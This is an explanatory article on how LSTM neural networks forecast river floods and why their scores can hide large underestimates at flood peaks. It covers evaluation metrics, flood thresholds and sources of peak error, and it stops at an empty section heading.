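# How reliable are deep-learning flood forecasts in hurricanes, tropical storms and other extreme events?

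## How does a neural network forecast a flood?

Flood forecasters predict, hours to days ahead, how much water a river will carry or how high it will be. For decades they relied on hydrological models, which calculate river flow from rainfall using physical equations or a simple accounting of stored water. Since about 2019, many hydrologists have turned to deep learning, which trains neural networks on past records to learn how weather relates to river flow. The standard network is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which keeps a memory of earlier inputs as it processes a time series. LSTMs are more accurate on average than the older models, and some are now used for public flood warnings, but their largest errors come at the peaks of rare floods.

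### From rainfall to flood peak

Rain falls on a catchment, or basin, which is the area of land that drains to one point on a river. Some of it soaks in and some runs off over the surface. If 25 mm falls in an hour on soil that can absorb only 15 mm, the other 10 mm runs off at once, even if the ground underneath is dry. This happens mostly in short, intense downpours and on clay, burnt or paved ground. In a long storm, gentler rain can fill the soil, and then almost all further rain runs off. Some water also flows underground, through old root channels or along the top of the bedrock, and reaches the river somewhat later. In humid regions, much of the river's first rise is older water that the new rain has pushed out of the soil.

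The same storm makes a bigger flood on wet ground than on dry, so a forecaster needs to know the weather of the past weeks and months as well as the rain to come. *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that only 18% to 44% of extreme annual floods coincided with maximum precipitation. Soil moisture and snow explained much of the mismatch.

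Discharge (streamflow) is the volume of water passing a point on a river per unit of time. Hydrologists often divide it by the catchment's area to get specific discharge, a depth in millimetres per day that they can compare directly with rainfall. If 50 mm runs off a catchment of 200 square kilometres in a day, 10 million cubic metres of water leave through the outlet, an average of about 116 cubic metres per second. The flow rises to a peak and then recedes, usually more slowly than it rose. A long, narrow catchment gives a lower and more drawn-out peak than a compact one of the same area, according to the teaching module *Overview of Runoff*. Paved ground delivers more water to the stream, and much faster. During one major storm in 2001, Peachtree Creek in Atlanta carried 7% of its flow for the year in a single day, according to the US Geological Survey's *Runoff*.

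Water level, or stage, is the height of the water surface at a gauge. On a sloping river, level and discharge rise together, and hydrologists usually measure the level and convert it to discharge with a curve fitted to occasional measurements of both. In the canals and wetlands of flat coastal land, the two may not rise together, because the ground hardly slopes and gates and pumps control the movement of water. A canal there can be dangerously high while barely flowing. Storm surge is the rise of the sea above the tide caused by a storm's wind and low pressure. It doesn't depend on rain over the catchment, but a high sea can stop rivers and canals from draining, so a hurricane may flood a coast from both the sea and inland. Most of the neural networks in public use forecast river discharge.

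### Four kinds of model

A process-based model computes the movement of water from equations for physical processes such as infiltration, evaporation and flow along the channel. One example is the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which feeds weather forecasts into a hydrological model that divides the land into grid cells. The equations contain parameters that nobody can measure everywhere, such as how readily a given soil drains, so modellers calibrate them by adjusting the values until the simulated discharge matches the records. Where there are no records, they use parameters from "donor" catchments nearby or in a similar climate. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ECMWF, lists heavy computation among the drawbacks of process-based models, along with a dependence on good weather data, which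 neural networks share.

A conceptual model is simpler. It treats the catchment as a few linked water stores, like leaking buckets, with calibrated parameters for how fast each one fills and empties. In the simplest version, the linear reservoir, the outflow is $Q = kS$, where $S$ is the water in the store and $k$ is the fixed fraction that leaves each day. HBV, a widely used model from Sweden, is a conceptual model. The variant that Baste and colleagues calibrated separately for each of their Swiss catchments has 14 parameters, two of which control how the runoff spreads over the following days.

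A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations with thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the output comes close to the observed discharge. Because the network contains no stores or equations for water, it can learn to compensate for biased rainfall data, which a model that conserves water cannot do. For the same reason, its output doesn't have to make physical sense.

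A hybrid model is a hydrological model whose parameters are set by a neural network. In the hybrid that Baste and colleagues tested, an LSTM supplies 210 parameters a day: 13 for each of 16 copies of HBV, and two for the routing that spreads the runoff over time. Each copy computes the discharge, and the model averages the 16 results. Because the water still has to pass through HBV's stores, the hybrid tracks water the way HBV does and shares the faults of that method. In four Swiss catchments it got the timing of the flow right but drifted further and further from the true volume, probably because the water balance in the data was wrong and the model could not correct it.

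### Inside the LSTM

An LSTM processes the weather record one day at a time. For each day $t$ it receives a list of numbers, $x_t$. Some are the day's weather, averaged over the catchment. The rest describe the catchment itself, including its area, slope, soil, land cover and typical climate, and stay the same every day. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, 2019) established this design, using five weather variables, 27 catchment attributes and sequences of 270 days. AIFL (Artificial Intelligence for Floods), ECMWF's LSTM, uses rainfall, air temperature, air pressure and two measures of radiation over 180 days, together with 203 attributes. Because the weather is averaged over the catchment, the network cannot distinguish a storm that soaked the whole area evenly from one that dropped the same total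 rain on a single tributary.

The network keeps two sets of numbers from one day to the next. The cell state, $c_t$, is its long-term memory. The hidden state, $h_t$, is the part of that memory which shows in the day's output. Both have one entry per memory cell; the Swiss model of Baste and colleagues has 64 cells and AIFL has 1,024. Three gates control what happens to the memory. A gate is a set of numbers between 0 (shut) and 1 (open), one for each cell, which the network works out afresh every day:

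$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

The weights $W$ and $U$ and the constants $b$ are learned in training. Each gate takes a weighted sum of today's input and yesterday's hidden state, adds a constant, and uses the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to convert the result into a number between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate $i_t$ how much of today's information is added, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the memory passes into the new hidden state.

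The new information itself, the cell input $g_t$, comes from the same ingredients:

$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is also S-shaped but runs from −1 to 1, so that a day's weather can push a cell either up or down. The memory then changes:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

Today's cell state is the surviving part of yesterday's plus the admitted part of today's news. (The symbol $\odot$ means that the multiplication goes cell by cell.) The hidden state follows from it:

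$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

That is, the network squeezes the memory into the range from −1 to 1 and scales it by the output gate. Finally a linear layer turns the hidden state into a discharge:

$$\hat{y}_t = b + \sum_j w_j h_{j,t}$$

The forecast $\hat{y}_t$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state. Each entry lies between $-1$ and $1$, so such a network cannot forecast a flood above a certain size.

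In a made-up example, one cell tracks the wetness of the soil and has a value of 0.8 before a storm. On the day of the storm, the forget gate is 0.98, the input gate is 0.5 and the cell input is 0.9, so the cell rises to 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.23. The output gate is 0.7, so the hidden state is 0.7 × tanh(1.23) = 0.59. If the linear layer multiplies this hidden state by 20 mm a day, the cell adds about 12 mm to that day's specific discharge. In the dry days afterwards, the input gate is 0 and the forget gate is 0.9, so the cell falls to 1.11 and then to 1.00, much as a river's flow recedes after a storm.

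Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* that LSTMs are useful in hydrology partly because, like a catchment, they have an internal state that their inputs change over time. But an LSTM's cell state has no units and doesn't have to conserve water, whereas a store in a conceptual model holds millimetres of water and must account for all the water entering and leaving it. If the LSTM's input gate stays nearly shut on a day of extreme rain, most of the information about that rain never enters the cell state.

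Training starts from random weights. The computer runs the network on past weather, compares the output with the observed discharge and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times; the first stage of AIFL's training allows up to a million updates. Modellers usually minimise the squared error after scaling it by how variable each river's flow is, so that rivers with large swings do not dominate the result.

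### One network for many catchments

LSTMs do best when trained on many catchments together, whereas conceptual and process-based models do best when calibrated to one catchment at a time. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues compared networks trained separately on each of 531 US catchments with networks trained on all 531 together. Joint training gave more accurate results on average, even in catchments with long records of their own. Accuracy kept rising as they added catchments, up to all 531, which suggests that training on more would improve it further.

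Networks are trained on many rivers together because big storms are rare. Ten years of records from one river may contain one large flood or none. Pooled records contain many, and a downpour without precedent in a dry catchment may look ordinary beside those of a humid one. The network also uses each catchment's attributes, so for the same rain it can predict a quick flood from steep, thin soil and a slow rise from a sandy plain. The joint network is not the most accurate on every river, and Kratzert and colleagues found no reliable way to tell in advance where a smaller one would do better, which is a problem for an agency responsible for a single river. They also surveyed 150 papers on LSTMs and river flow from 2021 to 2023 and found that 122 used models trained on individual catchments, so a weak result in this literature may reflect poor training more than any limit of the method.

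Training on many catchments also makes forecasts possible where nobody has measured the flow. A catchment is gauged if it has local flow records available for training, and ungauged if it has none. For an ungauged catchment, the network needs only the weather and the catchment's attributes, and it applies what it learned from other catchments. To test this, researchers withhold whole catchments from training. In a gauged test they withhold only a span of years, which makes the test easier, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it. Even for gauged catchments, neither AIFL nor Google's current model takes the river's latest measured flow as an input.

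LSTMs overtook the older models in the 2019 study. The network reached a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 0.76 across US catchments, against 0.68 for the best hydrological model calibrated separately for each catchment. NSE scores a whole flow record, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Later studies have repeated the result elsewhere. In Switzerland, Baste and colleagues obtained a median of 0.84 for the LSTM, 0.79 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV, over five years not used in training. All of these scores are for simulation, in which the models ran on past weather.

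### The two phases of a forecast

A real forecast depends on weather that has not happened yet, so the network runs in two phases. In the hindcast phase, it processes past weather up to the time the forecast is issued, so that its memory reflects the current state of the catchment. In the forecast phase, it continues from there on predicted weather, and its output for each coming day is the flood forecast. The lead time is the interval between issuing a forecast and the time it is for. AIFL processes 170 past days and then 10 forecast days. Google's current model, which Cohen, Amira and colleagues describe in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, processes 365 past days and then seven forecast days.

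The two phases use different data. For the past, Google's model can use satellite estimates of rain and an analysis of rain-gauge readings. For the future, it depends on two weather forecasts, one from ECMWF and one from GraphCast, an AI weather model. Archives of these forecasts go back only to about 2012 and 2016, so for earlier years Google trains the model on reanalysis, a consistent reconstruction of past weather from observations and a weather model.

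The first version of Google's model used one LSTM for the past and a second for the future, with a small network to pass the memory between them. Sometimes the second LSTM started from a state that it would never have reached in normal running, and the forecast jumped in its first few days while the memory settled, regardless of the rain. The second version avoids this handover by stacking two LSTMs that both run through the entire period. It also averages over whichever weather products are available on a given day, so it can still produce a forecast when a satellite feed is missing.

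This model supplies the river forecasts on Flood Hub, Google's public warning site. According to Hunt (2026) in *How can researchers use AI to predict a flood?*, the site covers 150 countries where more than 2 billion people live and forecasts river flooding up to seven days ahead. A separate model turns the predicted flow into a map of the area likely to flood. ECMWF shows AIFL forecasts for about 20,000 stations on a public map, according to Tazi, Grafberger and colleagues in *The Future of Hydrology*. Taccari and colleagues present AIFL as a complement to GloFAS. Flood Hub also has a model for flash floods in cities, but as of August 2026 the site did not forecast coastal flooding, including storm surge from hurricanes.

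## How is a flood forecast scored, and what can a good score hide?

Hydrologists score a model by running it over past years and comparing its output with measurements from the river. Some scores cover the whole record, including the hundreds of ordinary days between floods, while others cover only the floods. A model can score well on the whole record and still miss most of the floods.

### Scores for the whole record

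NSE compares the model's squared errors with those of a forecast that gives the river's average flow every day:

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_t$ is the observed discharge on day $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast and $\bar{y}$ the observed average. The score has no lower limit. The units cancel, so we can use NSE to compare rivers of very different size (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026, *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*).

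Squaring the errors gives large ones far more weight than small ones, and large errors tend to come with large flows. *RiverFormer* (2026), a paper on a newer type of forecasting network, notes that errors at high flow strongly influence NSE. But a model with a high NSE can still get the peaks wrong, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose that 100 mm runs off a catchment on one day of the year and 1 mm on each of the other 364. A forecast is perfect except on the flood day, when it predicts 60 mm. Its only error is 40 mm, or 1,600 when squared. The average flow is 1.27 mm a day, and the squared differences between each day's flow and that average add up to about 9,774, nearly all from the flood day. The NSE is therefore 1 − 1,600/9,774, or about 0.84, which is higher than the LSTM's median in the 2019 US study. Missing 40% of the flood lowered the score by only about 0.4², or 0.16.

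A longer record can hide the miss even more. If we add nine more years, each with a 50 mm flood that the model forecasts perfectly, the NSE rises to 0.95, even though the forecast for the largest flood of the decade is still 40% too low.

KGE combines three comparisons:

$$\mathrm{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(r-1)^2 + (\alpha-1)^2 + (\beta-1)^2}$$

The correlation $r$ measures how closely the forecast rises and falls with the river. The ratio $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the forecast flows divided by that of the observed flows, and $\beta$ is the average forecast flow divided by the average observed flow. In the example, $r$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.60 and $\beta$ is 0.91, which gives a KGE of 0.59. Taccari and colleagues use a modified version that first divides each standard deviation by the corresponding average flow, which would give 0.64.

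A forecast of the average flow every day scores 0 on NSE. On KGE it scores $1-\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.41, because it has no variability and no correlation with the river. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019), in *Inherent benchmark or not?*, list a series of studies that had treated a KGE of zero as the dividing line between good and bad models, as it is for NSE.

### Errors at the peak

Peak error is the difference between the forecast peak and the observed one, as a percentage of the observed peak. In the example it is −40%. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) calculate it for the largest flow of each year and ignore the sign.

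*Continental-scale streamflow modeling of basins with reservoirs* (2021) defines high-flow bias, often written FHV, as the percentage error in the total volume of the top 2% of flows, which is about seven days in one year of daily data. Hydrologists usually rank the forecast and observed flows separately, so a flood of the right size on the wrong day counts as correct. Peak timing error reveals that mistake because it measures the number of days between the observed and forecast peaks, averaged over many floods.

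The table gives these scores for four forecasts of the same made-up year.

| Forecast | NSE | KGE | Peak error | High-flow bias | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mm on the right day | 0.84 | 0.59 | −40% | −38% | 0 days |
| 100 mm, one day late | −1.01 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 1 day |
| Correct flood, but 0.5 mm too much every day | 0.99 | 0.61 | +0.5% | +3% | 0 days |
| 1 mm every day, no flood at all | 0.00 | −0.43 | −99% | −93% | no peak |

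The forecast that missed 40% of the flood has nearly the same KGE as the one that got it almost exactly right. A forecast that gets the size of a flood right but puts it a day late has a lower NSE than a forecast with no flood at all.

Knoben and colleagues produced similar contradictions with real US records. In a catchment with very uneven flow, they added 0.7 mm to every day's observed discharge, which nearly doubled the average. The altered record scored an NSE of 0.96 and a KGE of 0.03. In a steadier river, adding 0.45 mm a day gave an NSE of −0.95 and a KGE of 0.61. When they gave KGE's variability term five times the weight of the others, to emphasise peaks, the first catchment's KGE rose from 0.03 to 0.81. They recommend choosing the score and the benchmark to suit the purpose.

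NSE has no lower limit, so very low scores on a few rivers can pull the mean far down. AIFL's mean NSE across its test catchments is −3.26, while its median is 0.53. Researchers therefore usually report medians, which don't show how poorly a model does on its worst rivers. Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *The Abuse of Popular Performance Metrics in Hydrologic Modeling*, found that a handful of days can dominate both NSE and KGE, so a small difference between two models' scores may come from one or two storms.

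Scores also depend on which years are used for testing. Frame and colleagues found that NSE and KGE generally improved when they tested models only on years with large floods. They attribute this to the greater variability of flow in wet years, which raises correlations. They also found that high-flow bias was volatile across test periods.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A warning is a yes-or-no decision, so the scores for warnings start from a threshold. If both the forecast and the river exceed it, the forecast is a hit. If only the river does, it is a miss, and if only the forecast does, it is a false alarm. Precision and recall follow from the counts:

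$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The F1 score combines precision and recall as $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$. If a river has 10 floods and a model issues 12 alerts, six of them right, the precision is 0.5, the recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.55. F1 is low whenever either one is low, so a model can't get a good score by issuing an alert every day. Some papers report recall as the "probability of detection" and one minus precision as the "false alarm ratio".

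Counting this way ignores the size of the error. With a threshold of 70 mm, forecasts of 69 mm and 5 mm count as equally bad misses.

### Estimating the return period

Most studies set the threshold at a return period, such as the 10-year flood. To estimate it, hydrologists take the highest flow of each year on record and fit a probability curve to those values. US federal guidelines use the log-Pearson type III curve, which has three parameters fitted to the logarithms of the peaks, as USGS's *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency* describes. Taccari and colleagues use the simpler Gumbel curve, for which the flood with a return period of $T$ years is

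$$x_T = a - b \ln\left(-\ln\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{T}\right)\right)$$

where $a$ sets the curve's position and $b$ its spread. If $a$ is 25 mm and $b$ is 20 mm, the 10-year flood is 70 mm and the 100-year flood is 117 mm. The 100 mm flood in the example would then have a return period of about 43 years.

Few rivers have records as long as the return periods people want to estimate. According to USGS, an estimate needs at least ten years of data, and Frame and colleagues used records of 26 to 116 years. The USGS leaflet *100-Year Flood* puts the 100-year flood on the Big Piney River in Missouri at 44,300 cubic feet per second (about 1,250 cubic metres per second), with a 90% confidence interval from 36,600 to 56,400. It also shows that the estimate for the Cedar River in Iowa based on the first 20 years of records differs greatly from the one based on the full century.

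Rivers also change. Dams on the Green River in Washington State reduced its floods, and urban growth increased those of Boneyard Creek in Illinois. Feaster (2010) says in *Importance of record length with respect to estimating the 1-percent chance flood* that experts typically recommend updating flood statistics at regular intervals, such as every ten years. Frame and colleagues did not adjust for changes in climate or land use, because hydrologists have not agreed on a method. Re-estimating the threshold can therefore turn a forecast from a hit into a miss, even if the model and the river stay the same.

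### Thresholds from the river or from the model

The threshold for the forecast can come from the river's records or from the model's simulations of past flow. For a model-based threshold, researchers run the model over several decades of past weather, take the highest simulated flow of each year and fit the same kind of curve to those peaks. They then compare the forecast with the model's threshold, and the observed flow with the threshold from the river's records.

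Suppose a model always underestimates floods, so the 10-year flood is 70 mm in the river's records but only 45 mm in the model's simulations of the past. The river then reaches 100 mm, and the model forecasts 60 mm. The forecast is a miss if it has to exceed the observed threshold of 70 mm, but a hit if it only has to exceed the model's own threshold of 45 mm.

Model-based thresholds can correct for a steady bias. If the model's history follows a Gumbel curve with $a$ = 18 and $b$ = 12, a forecast of 60 mm is a 34-year flood in that history, not far from the 43 years of the real one. The model ranked the storm about right even though it got the amount wrong, so a forecaster who knows its bias could issue a useful warning. Model-based thresholds also work on rivers without gauges, which have no observed floods to set a threshold from. Taccari and colleagues add that forecasters at ECMWF would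 issue warnings from the model's thresholds, so a test should use them too. They caution that the forecast peaks are not reliable estimates of discharge without further correction.

The argument for observed thresholds is that real water levels cause the damage. Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, use hypothetical floods to show that model-based thresholds can penalise accurate forecasts. In their example, the flood threshold is 70 mm for the river and 45 mm for the model. If the river rises to 62 mm and the forecast is 61 mm, the test records a false alarm even though the forecast is nearly perfect. They accept that separate thresholds can correct for bias, but object to using them alone to judge how well a system warns of real floods. For ungauged rivers, they argue that confidence has to come first from good results on gauged rivers.

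The choice between model-based and observed flood thresholds can change the scores greatly. Taccari and colleagues scored the same AIFL forecasts with both. For 5-year floods, precision was 0.86 and recall 0.14 with model-based thresholds, compared with 0.37 and 0.35 with observed ones. For 10-year floods, model-based thresholds gave a precision of 1.00 but a recall of zero. Perfect precision means only that there were no false alarms, which is also true of a system that never issues an alert.

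They describe the high precision as partly an artefact, since a model that overestimates flow also has high thresholds, which suppress false alarms. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they also report that AIFL's 10-year and 20-year thresholds average about 90% of the observed ones, and a lower threshold can only produce more alerts. The figures show that precision and recall mean little unless the threshold is known.

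During the Belgian floods after Storm Henk in January 2024, the river at the Straimont gauge, which drains 182 square kilometres, peaked at 56.5 cubic metres per second, just above the observed 5-year threshold of 55.1. By AIFL's thresholds, which are unusually low at this gauge, that peak would be a 20-year flood or larger. For the following day, the model forecast about 70 cubic metres per second and the river carried 53. At the 5-year level, this was a false alarm under both the observed and AIFL's thresholds, but at the 20-year level it was a false alarm only under AIFL's.

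### Timing windows

A test also needs a rule for how close in time the forecast flood and the real one must be. Taccari and colleagues require both to cross their thresholds on the same day. Other tests accept a difference of up to two days either way, so an alert counts as correct if the flood comes on any of five days.

The same-day rule can be too strict. Daily weather data usually follow Coordinated Universal Time and river records follow local time, so a storm near midnight may have different dates in the two. A two-day error may matter little on a large river that stays in flood for two weeks, but in a small catchment the flood can be over in two days.

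Li and colleagues criticise Google for accepting the two-day difference when it tested its global model. They stress that timing error is different from lead time. If a forecast issued on Monday predicts a flood for Friday and the flood arrives on Wednesday, the lead time is four days and the timing error is two. A long lead time is an advantage, but here the error leaves people two days to prepare instead of four. When a model forecasts the present day's flow, a two-day error may mean that the flood has already passed.

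### Why alerts for rare floods are mostly wrong

A 100-year flood has a chance of about 1 in 36,500 of happening on a given day, if each flood lasts one day. Over 36.5 million days, such as 1,000 rivers watched for a century, there would be about 1,000 of these floods. A detector that catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on one flood-free day in 1,000 would catch 900 floods and raise about 36,500 false alarms. It would give the correct answer on 99.9% of days, but only 900 of its 37,400 alerts, or 2.4%, would be right.

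For 2-year floods, 55% of the same detector's alerts would be right, because there are 50 times as many floods to find. For half of its alerts to be right for 100-year floods, it could raise a false alarm only once in about 40,600 days, or 111 years. Precision for rare floods can therefore be compared between models only when the floods are equally rare. The share of alerts that are wrong (97.6% for 100-year floods) is also easy to confuse with the share of flood-free days that bring an alert (0.1%). Li and colleagues call the first the "false positive rate", a name that statisticians normally use for the second.

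Rare floods also happen too seldom to score each river separately. In the data that Li and colleagues re-examined, only about 260 of 5,065 catchments had a 100-year flood, and recall is undefined for the others. They therefore pooled the floods from all the catchments and calculated one score. Pooling makes the score more stable, but it hides the differences between rivers. The counting is still strict, so an alert for a 100-year flood counts as false if a 50-year flood occurs.

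## Why are the errors largest at the flood peak?

Flood forecasts are usually too low at the peak, and the shortfall is worst in the largest floods. Baste, Lerch and colleagues, in *The need for uncertainty* (2026), trained an LSTM on 15 years of records from 196 Swiss catchments and tested it on 20 later years. Its median NSE was 0.87. On the highest 0.1% of daily flows (1,233 values), its predictions were too low 94% of the time, by about 21 mm a day on average.

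Most of the causes affect every kind of hydrological model. Large floods are scarce in the records, the rain and flow data contain errors, and daily averages hide short storms. Neural networks also have to learn from examples how a catchment behaves, and they sometimes learn it wrongly.

### Too few large floods

The chance that a record of $n$ years contains at least one 100-year flood is $1 - 0.99^n$. For 30 years that is 26%, and for the 15 years in the Swiss study it is 14%.

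Rangaraj, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *How Effective are Large Time Series Models in Hydrology?*, trained 12 models to forecast water levels in the Everglades, the wetlands of southern Florida, on only 989 days of data. A record that short has less than a 3% chance of containing a 100-year flood. They also scored the models on extreme levels, but their threshold for high water was the 90th percentile, which water levels exceed on more than 30 days in an average year. A good score on that test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would forecast water levels in a hurricane.

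Training on many catchments together helps. The Swiss records total 2,940 catchment-years, in which we would expect about 29 floods of the 100-year size. But those peaks are spread over more than a million days of training data, and since one storm often floods several neighbouring catchments, they may come from only a few storms. Martel, Arsenault and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring the ability of LSTM-based hydrological models to simulate streamflow time series* that even the highest flow of each year is under-represented in training data.

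Scarcity also affects conceptual models, since modellers calibrate them to the same records, but it probably harms neural networks more. HBV's equations fix the general shape of its response to a huge storm, and calibration only has to set 14 parameters. The Swiss LSTM has about 23,000 weights, and its response to 200 mm of rain depends entirely on the training examples.

### The average of the possible outcomes

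Suppose that a storm will produce either 40 mm or 120 mm of runoff, with equal odds, and that nothing in the model's inputs shows which. If the model forecasts $c$, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(c-40)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(c-120)^2 = (c-80)^2 + 1600$$

The expected squared error is smallest when $c$ is 80, so a model trained on squared error will forecast 80 mm, which is not one of the possible outcomes. A forecast of 120 mm would double the expected squared error to 3,200. The best forecast under squared error is the conditional mean, the average of all the outcomes possible given the inputs. Scaling the errors by each river's variability doesn't change this, because the scaling is the same every day for a given river. Other loss functions lead to other summaries, such as the median, but a single number still can't show both outcomes.

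A forecast of 80 mm is correct on average because the errors cancel over many such storms. But if we then pick out the largest floods, we select only the storms that produced 120 mm, for which the forecast was 40 mm too low. So even a network that had learned the averages perfectly would still underestimate observed peaks to some degree. To check whether a network has a further fault, we can average the flows that followed all of its forecasts of about 80 mm. If the average is 100 mm, the network's forecasts are also too low for some other reason.

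Baste, Lerch and colleagues apply the argument to floods. Of ten storms that look alike in the data, perhaps only one causes an extreme flood, because the soil was already wet or there was snow on the ground. If nine storms each produce 10 mm of runoff and the tenth produces 100 mm, the forecast for all ten is their average, 19 mm.

In two of their Swiss cases, the rarity of the flood didn't match the rarity of the rain. On the Allondon near Geneva, in January 2004, it rained 49 mm one day and 56 mm the next, amounts that the area gets about every two years. The river rose to 51 mm a day, almost a 10-year flood, but the LSTM forecast 37 mm. On the Saltina in southern Switzerland, two days of rain beyond the 100-year amount caused only a 30-year flood, of 87 mm a day. The LSTM forecast 50 mm. Both forecasts were well below 72 mm, the highest value the LSTM produced anywhere in the test, so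 a ceiling on its output can't be the whole explanation for the errors.

Identical rain, soil and snow conditions would always produce the same flood. The range of possible outcomes comes from conditions that the data omit or get wrong, and most of the remaining causes of error at the peak widen this range.

### Errors in the measured rain

Random errors in the rain record make a model learn too weak a response to rain. In a simple example, half of the rain in a catchment runs off, and each storm brings either 40 or 80 mm, so the runoff is either 20 or 40 mm. The recorded rain is always 20 mm too high or too low, with equal odds.

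| Recorded rain | True rain | Average runoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 40 mm | 20 mm |
| 60 mm | 40 or 80 mm | 30 mm |
| 100 mm | 80 mm | 40 mm |

In the record, 80 mm more rain brings only 20 mm more runoff. A model fitted to these data will estimate runoff as 15 mm plus a quarter of the rain, although half the rain actually runs off. For a 200 mm storm, it will forecast 65 mm of runoff instead of the actual 100 mm. Its forecasts for small storms will be slightly too high.

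Statisticians call this effect attenuation. For one input and a straight-line relationship, the true slope shrinks by the factor

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is the spread of the true rain and $\sigma_{\text{error}}$ the spread of the errors. Both are 20 mm in the example, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), a general paper on machine learning, gives a loss of 1% when the errors are a tenth as large as the spread and 10% when they are a third as large. By that reckoning, rain data would have to be very poor for attenuation alone to halve a flood peak.

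More training data won't remove the effect, because it depends only on errors in the input. It persists even if the training set contains plenty of extremes and every flow reading is perfect. There is also no simple correction for an LSTM. The earlier paper in the series, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024), found that correcting for attenuation becomes very difficult, perhaps impossible, when there are several inputs or the relationship is curved, and both are true of river flow.

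The best evidence that poor rain data lower the forecast peaks comes from an experiment without neural networks. In *Why do our rainfall–runoff models keep underestimating the peak flows?*, Bárdossy and Anwar (2023) used a physically based model as a stand-in for the real river, so they knew the true rain everywhere. They then estimated the rain from different numbers of gauges, kept all other inputs the same, and ran both this model and a conceptual model calibrated to match it. Every method of filling in the rain between gauges led to underestimation, and both models forecast lower large flows when there were fewer gauges. A sparse network can easily miss the heaviest part of a storm. The experiment used a simulated river rather than a real one, which let them isolate a single cause.

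Some errors in rain data are systematic. For example, wind carries rain past the gauge, so it catches too little. *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems* (2023) describes a model that could adjust its rainfall input during training. It learned to add water when the recorded rain exceeded about 130 mm, which may mean the gauges caught too little in the heaviest storms. The adjustment improved overall results only slightly.

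Neural networks can learn to compensate for errors in measured rainfall, and *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* reports that forcing a model to conserve water seems to reduce its overall skill. But a network can only learn a correction that appears often enough in the records. If gauges miss much more rain in a hurricane than on an ordinary wet day, the records may contain too few hurricanes for the network to learn the correction. Real forecasts also have errors in the predicted rain.

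### Short storms in daily averages

Most of the LSTMs described so far take in one rainfall total per day. Suppose a catchment's soil can absorb 15 mm an hour. If 60 mm falls in two hours, 30 mm runs off. If the same 60 mm falls evenly over 24 hours, none does. The model gets the same input for both days, so if the two kinds of storm are equally common, it will forecast 15 mm of runoff for each.

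Averaging over the catchment has a similar effect. A storm that drops 100 mm on one fifth of the area and nothing elsewhere averages 20 mm over the catchment. If the soil can hold 30 mm, 20 mm spread evenly causes no runoff, but the concentrated storm leaves 70 mm to run off that fifth, or 14 mm averaged over the whole catchment.

The discharge data are averages too. If a small river carries 300 cubic metres per second for three hours and 20 for the other 21, its daily average is 55. A perfect daily forecast would therefore be less than a fifth of the peak flow. The standard scores wouldn't show this gap, because they compare the forecast with the same daily average.

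Neural networks share this problem with conceptual models that run on daily catchment averages. A process-based model with small grid cells and hourly steps can avoid much of it if the rain data are detailed enough. LSTMs can also run on hourly data, but they often still take a single rainfall value for the whole catchment at each step.

### Flow readings in a flood

The observed peak may itself be wrong. Hydrologists convert water level to discharge using a curve fitted to past measurements. Few of those measurements come from large floods, so hydrologists often have to extend the curve beyond the data at the peak. Two curves that agree at a level of 3 metres differ by 15% at 6 metres if discharge rises with the square of the level in one and with the power 2.2 in the other.

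The same error in reading the level also causes a larger error in discharge when the river is high, because the river's cross-section is larger (Peng, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Quantification of Data and Model Uncertainty for Deep Learning-based Streamflow Prediction*). With a curve of $Q = 20h^2$, a reading 10 cm too high adds about 4 cubic metres per second to the discharge when the river is 1 metre deep, and about 20 when it is 5 metres deep.

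Random errors in the flow readings don't flatten the learned response as errors in the rain do, and they average out over many floods, though perhaps not over a handful. A rating curve that consistently gives flows that are too low at high water is worse, because the model learns the low values and then scores well against them. Errors in the flow readings also affect estimates of return periods. *How measurement errors affect our understanding of floods magnitude?* found that random errors added to the recorded peaks of four Iowa watersheds could lead to significant underestimates of flood size.

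### When the soil is full

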